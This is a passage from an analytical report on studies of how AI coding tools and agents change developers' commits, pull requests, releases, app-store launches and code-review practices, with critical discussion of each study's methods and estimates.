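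Applying each quarter's percentage to its average output gives a rough estimate of the change in total commits. By this estimate, the total rose by about 23% with code completion and 70% with interactive agents, and autonomous agents added about 11%. The order stays the same, but the effects are much smaller than the headline figures. The bottom row of the table is probably the most relevant to employers, because people who make 20 commits a week are closest to full-time programmers. In that group, interactive agents had about three times the effect of code completion, and the commits that autonomous agents wrote added only 7%.

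### Did newer models raise the effect?

The interactive effect fell from 115% to 90%, then rose to 109%. Developers may have learned to use the tools better, or the tools may have improved. To separate these explanations, Demirer and colleagues followed only the people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Because these people all started at nearly the same time, the researchers can match a change in their output to a date.

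Agent users' extra output declined at first, then held steady while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released on 24 November 2025. The earliest users of Copilot's code completion in 2022 showed no such rise, and as far as the researchers know, the model behind it did not change during the months they studied. The researchers conclude that the later gains came more from better models than from practice.

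This is firmer evidence than programmers' own accounts that something changed at the end of 2025, because it records what people did. But the series is short, with only about five weeks between the release and the end of the year. The comparison with 2022 also doesn't fully rule out practice as the cause, since practice could matter more for an agent than for code completion, which takes little learning. However, gradual learning would be unlikely to produce a sharp rise just after a release. Demirer and colleagues also cite research by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, who found that Cursor users sent its agent 44% more messages per week after the model releases of late 2025. This shows heavier use, but some of the extra messages may be corrections.

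If agents' effect on coding activity changes with the underlying model, any single percentage estimate will soon be out of date. The preferred estimate requires at least 21 weeks of data, and Anthropic replaced its leading model twice in about six months.

### Is the increase really an effect of the tools?

Demirer and colleagues' method can be checked for code completion, because Cui and colleagues tested the same product in randomised trials at about the same time. Demirer and colleagues estimate that code completion raised commits by 36%, which they regard as consistent with the 26% increase in the trials. But the 26% is for pull requests. Commits rose by 14% in the trials, which was not statistically significant. DX's *Copilot’s impact on productivity* points out that pull requests were the only measure that rose significantly at Microsoft. Demirer and colleagues' own estimate for pull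 requests is an increase of 11%.

| Effect of code completion on | Randomised trials | GitHub records |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 26% | 11% |
| Commits | 14% | 36% |

The trials were so imprecise that these differences could be due to chance. Both methods indicate a gain, but their estimates of its size agree less closely than they appear to. The observational method may well overstate the effect on commits.

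A second check applies the same method to two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra features, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Adopters of each tool had a burst of coding activity that faded within about five weeks. Demirer and colleagues describe the long-run effect of GitHub Pro as zero, although their chart shows 14%, an estimate based on fewer than 1,200 adopters. Docker's long-run effect was 23%.

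Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the researchers treat its effect as the most that a burst of enthusiasm could explain. Subtracting Docker's 23 points from the 109% effect for interactive agents leaves 86%, and subtracting them from the effect for Copilot's agent mode leaves about 20%. For code completion, the closest comparison is GitHub Pro, whose adopters also subscribed in 2022. Subtracting its 14 points leaves 22%. These subtractions are crude, and some people who adopted Docker in 2025 were probably also using AI. But the results suggest that self-selection could account for a good part of the smaller effects and only a modest part of the largest ones.

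Matching on past commits still can't account for people who install Claude Code because they are about to start a large project. The comparison with Docker helps, because people also adopt Docker for new projects, but those who adopt a new AI agent may be planning more ambitious ones.

The study also covers only public code. GitHub's internal data for November 2025 show that the study's method identifies 24% of the people who used Copilot's cloud agent. The researchers could see 73% of those people's work with the agent, so the study represents them fairly well. It has little information about the other three quarters of users, many of whom may work on private code for an employer.

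Commits are a questionable unit too, because an agent may save its work more often than a person would. Demirer and colleagues found that the average number of lines per commit did not fall after adoption, and Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than those by people alone. Agents are therefore unlikely to be just splitting the same code into smaller commits, but they could be writing more code for the same job. For example, if a developer would fix a bug with 100 lines in one commit and an agent uses 300 lines in two, the number of commits doubles and the average commit is 50% longer, but only one bug is fixed. Demirer and colleagues also found a much smaller effect on releases than on commits, which is another reason not to treat commits as a measure of finished software.

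### Evidence from companies

Two studies of professional programmers count pull requests. In one, Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied companies that use Cursor. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), companies where the agent was the default way of using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests than similar companies without it. The share of changes that developers soon had to reverse did not rise significantly, and bug fixes made up a smaller share of the work.

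The full data cover tens of thousands of developers in 1,000 organisations, but the 39% comes from comparing 24 companies with the agent to eight without. With so few companies for comparison, one company's unusually slow quarter could shift the result. LeadDev also mentions a rise of more than 25% in adopters' weekly merges, but doesn't explain how that figure relates to the 39%. The study came out in November 2025, too early to include much use of Opus 4.5.

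Oskar Schulz, the president of Cursor, publicised the findings on the company's website. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz (2025) called the effect of agents on productivity an open question, and LeadDev quotes him as warning that no definitive measure of it exists yet.

Sarkar's 39% is roughly similar to the 26% from the code completion trials, and both estimates are too uncertain to show that the agent did more. But the earlier trials compared Copilot with no AI coding tool, whereas Cursor already offered code completion and chat before its agent, so at least some of the 39% is probably in addition to the older tools' effect.

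Microsoft has much more data on its own engineers. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 of them over 43 weeks of 2025. All three work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They compared each engineer's busier Copilot weeks with the same person's weeks without it, using a model of roughly this form:

log(expected pull requests) = engineer + week + *a* × coding hours + *b* × browser hours + Copilot use

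The *engineer* term accounts for lasting differences between people, such as skill and role, and the *week* term for holidays and company-wide deadlines. Compared with weeks without Copilot, engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light use, 39% more with moderate use and 41% more with heavy use. An engineer who finishes two pull requests in a week without Copilot would finish about 2.8 in a week of heavy use, given the same hours in the code editor and the browser.

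The researchers then checked whether engineers simply use Copilot more in weeks when they are already productive. Use of Microsoft's AI features in Word, Excel and similar programs predicted almost no change in pull requests. An engineer's Copilot use predicted only 1–2% more pull requests from teammates, so team deadlines are an unlikely explanation. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks of heavy Copilot use, so they did not write more simply by reviewing less.

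These checks are thorough, but the kind of work can still vary from week to week. Copilot makes suggestions as people type, and the measure of use is the number of suggestions. An engineer who spends 20 hours typing new code will see far more of them than one who spends 20 hours tracing an old bug, and will probably finish more pull requests even if Copilot contributes nothing. Heilman and colleagues report that their result still holds after a check for easier types of task, but they acknowledge that the design can't prove what caused the increase.

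Their study also provides little evidence about agents. It combines all of Copilot's features in the code editor and leaves out its command-line agent, which was not generally available for most of the period. A request for an agent to work on a whole feature counts as a prompt in the same total as a suggestion for the next line. An engineer who delegates 20 tasks in a week could therefore rank as a light user, below a colleague who sees 50 suggestions. The 41% estimate is evidence about professional use of an AI tool during 2025, an unknown share of which involved agents.

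### More output without faster tasks

A rise in commits doesn't show that any particular task takes less time. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a small experiment comparing Copilot with the agent OpenHands, illustrates why, because it recorded participants' working time separately from the total time. The researchers recruited 20 students who used Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. In April and May 2025, each student spent 40 minutes with each tool on the same type of task, either fixing a bug in a large existing project, adding a feature to one, or collecting and analysing data from the web. The researchers chose problems that agents had failed to solve alone.

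Participants solved 60% of the tasks with the OpenHands agent and 25% with Copilot (p = 0.02). Those who succeeded worked for an average of 12.5 minutes with OpenHands and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. But the total time, including the time the agent worked by itself, was about 28 minutes with either tool, according to RDEL.

The comparison of times is weak evidence. If everyone attempted one task with each tool, only five people (25%) solved theirs with Copilot, and those tasks may have been easier than the additional ones that others solved with the agent. Several of the researchers also worked for All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, and a 40-minute session with students is very different from professional work. Still, the study shows how an agent can halve the effort a task takes without finishing it any sooner.

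How much people produce then depends on what they do while the agent works. One participant described "just kind of sitting there." The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* includes advice to spend such pauses on a subtask or on planning the next question. If a developer used the pauses to direct a second agent, and switching between the two lengthened each task from 28 minutes to 40, she would still complete about 1.4 times as many tasks in a day.

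The slowdown in METR's first trial is harder to reconcile with more commits, because METR counted the developers' working time and not just the time that passed. Output over a week depends on more than speed, however:

commits per week = hours spent × tasks finished per hour × commits per task

If tasks take 19% longer, a developer finishes 0.84 times as many per hour. For her commits to still rise by 109%, her hours on public projects multiplied by her commits per task must grow by a factor of 2.09 ÷ 0.84, or about 2.5. For example, she might spend 1.5 times as many hours and make 1.66 times as many commits per task. Both increases are possible, since several of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort, and Demirer and colleagues did not measure hours. Heilman and colleagues held coding hours constant, so longer hours in the editor can't explain their result.

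The developers, tasks and tools also differed. METR's participants had averaged nearly six commits a week on a single project they knew well, while the median Claude Code adopter had been making three a week across all public projects. METR fixed its list of tasks in advance, but in the GitHub data, if a developer takes on a project they would never have attempted by hand, every commit to it counts as a gain. The agent adopters also had newer tools.

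In METR's own trial, developers took 19% longer to do the same work when they could use AI, but the trial would have shown a 24% gain if it had measured productivity in lines of code per hour. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. Since the work also took longer, they wrote about 1.47 ÷ 1.19, or 1.24, times as much code per hour actually worked.

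## How much of the extra code becomes released software?

When developers adopt an AI tool, lines of code usually rise far more than releases do. Demirer and colleagues used GitHub data to estimate each tool's effect at six stages of production. Developers who adopted interactive agents changed 741% more lines of code, but releases from their projects rose by only 20%. The researchers attribute the difference to a bottleneck, because people still have to turn code into finished software and AI has sped up that work less.

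### From lines of code to releases

The table gives average effects in weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, as a percentage of what developers produced before. The last column counts only the agent's own work.

| Stage | Code completion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
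| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

Each week, the release figure counts how many of the projects a developer committed to in the past 12 weeks had at least one release. A project counts once even if it released three versions that week, and anyone on the project may have published them. A developer can therefore raise the figure just by contributing to more projects. Interactive agents increased the number of projects that developers worked on by 26%, so releases per project may not have risen at all.

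The release estimates also cover far fewer people. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the researchers had to drop everyone whose projects had no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. Of the 121,000 agent adoptions used for the commit estimate, about 14,000 remain. Developers who already publish software are probably busier than the rest, and busy developers gained less on every measure. The smaller effect on releases than on commits may therefore come partly from comparing different people.

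The change in releases differed widely between tools. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code (standard error 6 percentage points), but there was no detectable increase with Copilot's agent mode (1%, standard error 8) or Codex (0.2%, standard error 4).

How active developers were before adoption matters even more. Demirer and colleagues also split the adopters of interactive agents into ten equal groups, or deciles, by earlier output. They ranked developers separately for each measure, so the people in a row of this table aren't the same in every column.

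| Earlier output | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest decile | 13,109% | 1,285% | 262% | 59% |
| Fifth decile | 220% | 91% | 86% | 35% |
| Ninth decile | 14% | 25% | 26% | 10% |
| Highest decile | −3% | 12% | 9% | −1% |

The study averages each developer's percentage change, so much of the 741% increase comes from people who had written very little code. For developers in the middle of the range, lines of code roughly tripled and releases rose by about a third.

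The researchers' claim that the decline from code to release holds across activity levels is only partly true. In the two busiest deciles, lines rose less than commits. The researchers limit the influence of extreme values, which may hide very large increases among the busiest people. For developers who already produced a lot, the clearest decline comes late, between pull requests and releases.

### Why autonomous agents have no release figure

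The cloud agents in the study can open a pull request but can't publish a release, so they make no releases themselves. Their code can still end up in a release that a person publishes. But a release covers a whole project and may contain commits from the agent, its user and other contributors, so the researchers can't tell how much of it to credit to the agent.

The 30% increase in releases that the researchers report for all tools up to and including autonomous agents is therefore the 10% for code completion plus the 20% for interactive agents. It includes no separate estimate for autonomous agents.

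The study's closest estimate of how autonomous agents affect releases is the change among people who adopted a cloud agent, though it counts this change towards the interactive effect. Releases rose by 38% among adopters of Copilot's cloud agent and by 0.2% among adopters of Codex. These people also used interactive agents, so neither number isolates the effect of autonomous work. The gap between the numbers is a good reason not to assume that autonomous agents have no effect on releases, or that they have a large one.

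### The bottleneck model

Demirer and colleagues describe software production as a chain in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort. To make a pull request, for example, a developer needs commits and time to check that they fit together and to explain them. If she has twice as many commits but no more time, she will open more pull requests, but not twice as many.

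Let *A* be the factor by which output rises at one stage. If effort at the next stage stays the same, output there rises by a factor of:

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*θ* (theta) measures how much a stage's output grows when its input increases slightly. If *θ* is 0.75, 1% more input gives 0.75% more output. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how easily extra input can make up for missing effort. When *σ* is close to zero, input and effort are needed in fixed proportions, as when every pull request takes an hour of review. When *σ* is above 1, a large enough supply of code can largely replace the effort.

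The researchers chose the values that best reproduce the results for code completion. That tool helps only with writing code, so any gain at the later stages must have passed along the chain. The best fit is *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which gives *ρ* = −3.

Code completion raised lines by 228%, so the chain starts with 3.28 times as many lines. The predicted factor for files is:

[0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) = 0.271^(−1/3) = 1.54

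That is a gain of 54%. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives a gain of 30% for commits, and repeating the step gives 19% for pull requests, 13% for repositories and 9% for releases. Most of the loss comes at the first step, which is typical of this model when *σ* is below 1.

The formula also caps the gain in files at 59%, because as *A* grows without limit, *A*^(−3) shrinks to zero, leaving 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Four steps later, the gain in releases would be at most 9.5%, barely more than the 9.1% that the model predicts for code completion. If the model is right, tools that only write code were already close to their maximum effect on releases in 2022.

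But the ceiling depends heavily on *σ*. If *σ* were 0.5 instead of 0.25, unlimited input could raise the next stage's output by 300%, and at 1 or above there would be no limit. The researchers fitted two numbers to five results and give no margin of error for either. They call the model highly stylised and treat the values as suggestive.

### Where the model fails for agents

The researchers then asked what would happen if interactive agents also did nothing but write code. They started the chain at 8.41 times as many lines and kept the same *θ* and *σ*.

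| Stage | Code completion: predicted | Code completion: observed | Interactive agents: predicted | Interactive agents: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% | 58% | 187% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 20% | 65% |
| Repositories | 13% | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The predictions for agents are much too low, especially at the early stages. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help directly with later stages, for instance by editing several files at once or summarising changes for a pull request. As tools take over more stages, the bottleneck moves closer to release.

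In this model, help at a later stage increases releases more because less of the gain is lost before release. With the fitted values, 50% more lines of code would raise releases by 6%, while 50% more pull requests would raise them by 18%. A tool that made review or testing moderately faster could therefore increase releases more than one that made coding much faster.

The poor fit has other possible explanations. The model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but a developer who saves ten hours of coding can spend some of them on testing and publishing. Releases would then rise by more than the predicted 9% even if the agent only wrote code. The researchers acknowledge that developers would probably shift their time this way, but left it out to keep the formula manageable. Another possible explanation is that the model's values come from developers who adopted Copilot in 2022 and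 had been about three times as active as those who later adopted agents.

For autonomous agents, the model predicts files and commits well, but it predicts only a 20% increase in pull requests, and the observed increase was 72%. The obvious reason is that these agents deliver their work as pull requests. A developer who used to commit small fixes straight to the main code will get a pull request for every fix she delegates. The study counts every opened pull request, merged or not, so the 72% increase doesn't show that agents have made it easier to get changes accepted.

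How far the bottleneck can move may depend on what people know that the tools don't. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* quotes Demirer as saying that AI can resolve bottlenecks in processes that aren't defined by technical or institutional knowledge. Much of what slowed the maintainers in METR's first trial involved knowledge of that kind, such as the compatibility rule that nobody had written down.

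### Does the decline prove that there is a bottleneck?

The decline is similar for the non-AI tools that Demirer and colleagues used to check the commit estimates. After developers adopted Docker, the lines they changed rose by 183%, files by 68%, commits by 23%, pull requests by 22%, repositories by 4% and releases by 12%. Starting from the 183% rise in lines, the formula gives 52%, 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% for the later stages, in the same order, which is fairly close to the measured increases.

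Docker doesn't write code. If its adopters were simply busier, they presumably also had more time for reviewing and publishing, so the model, which treats that time as fixed, shouldn't apply to them. A simpler explanation is that lines of code vary more than other measures. One large new project can add 50,000 lines to someone's monthly total but only one repository and perhaps one release. This probably also explains some of the decline after people adopt AI tools.

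The effect on releases can also be compared with Docker's. The 10% increase with code completion is no larger than the 12% increase with Docker. The 20% increase with interactive agents is 8 percentage points larger than Docker's, but if the two estimates are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. This comparison may slightly understate the agents' effect, since Docker may itself help people release software. Still, the evidence that agents increased releases at all is much weaker than the evidence that they increased commits.

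Verbose code explains another part of the decline, but mainly in the first two stages. The increase also shrinks from 109% for commits to 20% for releases. Demirer and colleagues add that code completion shows the same decline, even though a programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

They also considered whether developers with AI split the same work into more commits or pull requests. They argue that splitting would make the decline look smaller because it inflates the later counts. That is true of the drop from lines to commits, but splitting would make the drop from commits to releases look larger. Their finding that commits did not get shorter is better evidence against splitting.

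A longer study might also find a larger increase in releases. The estimates end 30 weeks after adoption, and some of the code written in those weeks will have reached users later. The effect on releases built up gradually, whereas the effect on commits jumped immediately.

A bigger problem is that a count of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains. Suppose a project releases a new version every month, usually with 20 fixes. If agents help the team finish 40, commits double and users get twice as many fixes, but there is still only one release a month. Busy projects are more likely to have a fixed schedule like this, which may be one reason the decile with the most releases showed no increase. Some software also reaches users without a GitHub release, such as a website whose owners put every merged change online immediately.

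Developers may never have meant to release some of the extra code. When a small program takes an afternoon instead of a week, people write more tools for themselves and try more ideas they later drop. This code raises the early counts without becoming a release, even though no reviewer is holding it up.

### More new apps, but no more early use

Counting apps in app stores avoids some of these problems, because each app is a finished product that people can install. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four marketplaces from 2020 to May 2026. For the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, they used repeated snapshots of the catalogue so that they could count apps that were later removed. Their SourceForge count comes from a single list of projects, so it misses removed ones.

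| Marketplace | New items per month before agents | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 (April 2026) |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025), after a long fall from over 120,000 | About 60,000 (mid-2026) |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 (mid-2026) |
| SourceForge (mostly desktop software) | No clear change | No clear change |

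The growth in Apple's store fits the spread of agents best, since it began in 2025 and sped up in 2026. Chrome extensions began increasing in 2024, before the first widely used agents, and the researchers suggest that earlier AI tools may have been enough for such simple programs. The stores don't record whether a developer used AI, so timing is the only evidence linking AI to the growth. Developers may have built some of the new apps because people want products with AI features, not because AI made the apps easier to build.

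The additional apps have not increased total early use. For three of the marketplaces, the researchers added up the use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. They used ratings for Apple's store, which doesn't publish download figures, and downloads for the other two. The totals for Apple and Google stayed roughly level between 2024 and 2025. Chrome's fell, but it had been falling before agents arrived.

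A growing share of new apps had almost no users. In Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%, and the share of Google Play apps with 100 downloads or fewer rose by a smaller amount.

Demirer and colleagues conclude from this that the new apps didn't give users better matches for their needs either, since a well-matched app should attract at least a small audience. The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The share of Apple apps reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of apps grew. Since 21% of 50,000 new apps a month is 10,500 and 14% of 100,000 is 14,000, more apps may have found a small audience than before, even though a larger share failed. An app built for a club of eight members would also count as a failure, however useful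 it was to them.

The flat totals have two main explanations. The additional apps may be worse, either because their makers skipped the testing and polishing that AI has not made much easier or because easy coding attracts people with weaker ideas. Or the additional apps may be as good as earlier ones but hard to find, because users' time and the top places in search results don't grow with the number of apps. Faster review would not help in the second case. The researchers say they can't distinguish between the two explanations with their data.

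Three months is also a short time for an app to become popular, and the sample covers little more than a year in which agents were available. Store counts don't include improvements to existing apps, such as when a bank uses agents to fix bugs in its app.

### Software inside companies

The public GitHub projects and the app stores do not cover the software that companies write for their own use, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton helps fill this gap. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), they used records from Jellyfish, a platform for analysing engineering work, on more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. They compared each company before and after it adopted AI tools.

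After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which they completed features, as recorded in task-tracking systems such as Jira, did not change significantly.

These increases are much smaller than those on GitHub. They cover whole companies, including staff who rarely use an agent, and full-time programmers who were already busy. In the GitHub data, the increase shrinks steeply between lines of code and pull requests. Here, pull requests rose almost as much as lines of code, and most of the shrinkage came between the pull request and the completed feature. The busiest GitHub users showed a similar pattern.

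The company data also help with the problem that a count of releases doesn't show how much each one contains. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the size and complexity of tasks did not change after companies adopted AI, so teams were apparently not finishing the same number of larger features. The headline is slightly misleading, because the study measured completed tasks and features, not releases. Neither news report gives a confidence interval, so we can't tell whether the study rules out a modest gain.

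Data from CircleCI, which sells software for automatically building and testing code, suggest a similar gap. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, 28 million runs of CircleCI customers' build and test processes showed a great deal of activity on separate branches but flat or falling throughput on the main branch. By contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that merged pull requests in public GitHub projects grew faster from early 2025 than they had before. Much of the additional public code is therefore merged, even if it doesn't lead to many more releases.

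Chen and Stratton attribute the missing features to slower code review. They think review could speed up if agents wrote code that needed less checking, but Infobae reports that their data don't yet show this.

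## Do review and integration costs persist when agents write the code?

Chen and Stratton thought agents failed to speed up finished features because code review was slow, but they couldn't show this without records of who read each change and how long it waited. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed such records from one software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The developers roughly doubled their output, and the company kept up largely by automating more of the review and having people read a smaller share of the code.

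### A target of twice as many pull requests

The company sells online customer support software and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set them a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The engineers had unlimited use of commercial AI tools, at first mainly Cursor and later Claude Code, and the researchers had usage logs from both.

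By April 2026, ten months after the announcement, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31. Average monthly spending on Claude Code rose much faster, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

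He and colleagues found little sign that developers split their work into smaller pull requests in response to the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The extra requests weren't mostly routine chores either. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, 2.1 times as many that added features and 2.6 times as many that fixed bugs. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase.

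These checks don't measure how much useful work the code did. Requests became longer without touching more files, which could mean the code was wordier. The researchers also had no record of the bugs or features behind each request, and some of the extra bug fixes may have repaired faults that AI had introduced.

### How much of the doubling came from AI?

The factor of 2.09 includes everything that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing adopters with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their preferred model has this form:

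log(pull requests) = developer + month + *a* × adopted + *b* × log(1 + *L*)

The first two terms work as in Heilman and colleagues' model of Microsoft's engineers, but with months instead of weeks, so the *month* term also absorbs any effect of the target. *L* is the developer's total number of AI-written lines by the end of the previous month. The estimates are 0.11 for *a*, an immediate gain of about 12%, and 0.025 for *b*. At April 2026 usage levels, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, which gives the researchers' main estimate, a factor of 1.46.

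The researchers conclude that most of the gain builds up as developers use the tools. That is less certain than it sounds, because in their formula the first thousand AI-written lines alone add 0.025 × log(1,001), or 0.17. This is nearly two thirds of the 0.27 estimated for accumulated use, and a keen user could reach a thousand lines within weeks. Part of the apparent benefit of long use may therefore be the effect of adoption itself, appearing a month later. The researchers acknowledge that productive developers also accumulate AI-written lines faster, so high output may cause heavy use as well as result from it.

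A simpler version of the model leaves out accumulated use and summarises the effect of adoption as a single average change. The table gives the results of both versions.

| What the estimate measures | Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw increase per active developer | Early 2025 with April 2026 | 2.09 |
| Effect at April 2026 levels of use | One adjustment for all months after the target | 1.72 |
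| Effect at April 2026 levels of use (main estimate) | Separate adjustment for every month | 1.46 |
| Average step at adoption | One adjustment for all months after the target | 1.42 |
| Average step at adoption | Separate adjustment for every month | 1.22 |
| Average step at adoption (Callaway–Sant'Anna method) | Only developers who had not yet adopted | 1.18, not significant |
| Average step at adoption (Borusyak method) | Only developers who had not yet adopted | 1.14, weakly significant (p < 0.10) |

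The last two estimates are the strictest because they never compare new adopters with people who already have AI. Both put the average step below 1.42, but neither directly tests the 1.46, which also counts accumulated use.

He and his colleagues think the strict methods understate the effect. Output rose steeply across the company in early 2026, even among developers who had not adopted AI, and these methods exclude that shared rise from the estimated effect of AI. The objection has some merit, since 36 of the 113 supposed non-adopters had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. But people without AI could also have merged more because the company had made approval easier, in which case the smaller estimates would be closer to the tools' effect. The evidence for a gain is fairly good, but the gain could be anywhere from modest to large.

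The study also couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. The researchers added a term for each of three model releases and estimated that output fell by about 12% after Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell a further 19% after Opus 4.5, and then rose 85% after Opus 4.6. As a test, they added a made-up release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and estimated a 21% fall after it, so the terms evidently reflected other changes over time. AI use rose across the company during the same months, and the logs don't record which model anyone used.

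These results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the jump that Demirer and colleagues saw on GitHub after the release of Opus 4.5. The logs also don't show whether a developer watched Claude Code work or left it running, so the study covers a mixture of interactive and autonomous use.

### Older code gained less

In repositories that the company created from 2022 onwards, adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44%. In older repositories, the increase was 12% and not statistically significant. The difference between the two increases was statistically significant.

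METR suspected that the size and age of the projects in its first trial partly explained the slowdown, but its evidence was mainly developers' comments. The company's data are better evidence for that explanation, and they suggest that old code remained harder for AI to work with after the tools had improved. However, they don't show a slowdown, because the estimate for older code is slightly positive and measures output, not the time a given task takes.

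The code's age may not be the only cause, since the company's old core is written in Ruby, while its newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go. Developers may also have shifted their effort to newer projects. If AI makes those projects more attractive and a developer spends one day less each week on the old core, her count there falls even if AI helps her equally with both.

### Who read the extra code?

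The company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The share of requests on which human reviewers wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. Reviewers approved about half of all requests without comment throughout. The next table applies these shares to the rise in volume, starting from 100 requests.

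| What people did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing on record | 11 | 99 |
| Total requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about 1.7 times as many requests as before. The number of reviewers grew by almost as much, which is consistent with the study's finding that the median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout. Approvals without comments doubled per reviewer. If the company had still required comments on 39% of requests and reviewers could not have commented on more than 65, it would have had to stop at 167 requests instead of 310.

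Demirer and colleagues assume that a person has to check the agent's work, so review capacity limits useful output in their formula. This company exceeded that limit by no longer requiring a person to check many changes. Late in the period, it began sending some requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Of the requests, 84% had an automated review and 32% had no human review. Therefore, at least 16% had only an automated review, and at most 16% had no review of either kind.

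An approval without comments is hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to say, or may have approved the code without reading it. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where agents acted through people's own accounts, so an approval under an employee's name was weaker evidence that the employee had reviewed anything. He et al. identified automated reviewers by their account names, behaviour and standard phrases. This method could miss an agent that approves without comment from a person's account, so the true share of human review may be below 68%.

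Programmers often say that heavier review loads lead to shallower reading. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to sort 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads by their claims about review, then built a causal theory from those claims. One practitioner wrote that engineers with 200 AI-written requests to review in a single work cycle are "skimming, not reading". The theory also includes a feedback loop in which people who read less code understand less of it, which makes them worse reviewers of the next change. The researchers did not test these practitioners' beliefs, but the growth in silent approvals fits the claim that heavier loads lead to shallower reading.

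### Longer waits for AI-written code

AI-labelled pull requests took longer to get through review than other requests that the same developer opened in the same month, after an adjustment for size. The wait for a first human review was about 15% longer, and the time from that review to a decision was 20% longer. From first commit to decision, the whole process took 22% longer. (The calculations use logarithms, so the total need not lie between its parts.)

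AI-labelled requests drew 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He et al. take this to mean that reviewers looked at them more closely, not that the code needed more rework. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

The delay is hard to estimate precisely from this comparison. The actual wait for a decision probably differed by more than 20%, because AI-labelled requests were about 56% longer than the others and the adjustment removes any delay caused by length. But about 90% of requests carried the AI label by the end, and the few without it may have been unusual, for example tiny edits that were quicker to type than to delegate.

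Delays across the company as a whole seemed to ease. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure then fell. But among requests on which a person had written a comment, the same figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Careful review was no faster than before the surge, but fewer requests were going through it.

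As with the Copilot trials, these waits don't show how many hours people spent reviewing.

### What merge and revert rates miss

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and adopting AI did not raise that share among a developer's own requests. We might expect more reverts if thinner review had let in much more bad code. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as nearly flat, although it means the share of unmerged requests rose from 9% to 15%.

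The merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the standard for merging has changed. Reverts are more informative, but they capture only faults that someone notices, traces to a particular change and fixes by undoing that whole change. Suppose an agent introduces a rounding error into a billing program. Three months later, an accountant spots it and a developer corrects the one faulty line. The revert count would not include this error, even if it had affected thousands of invoices.

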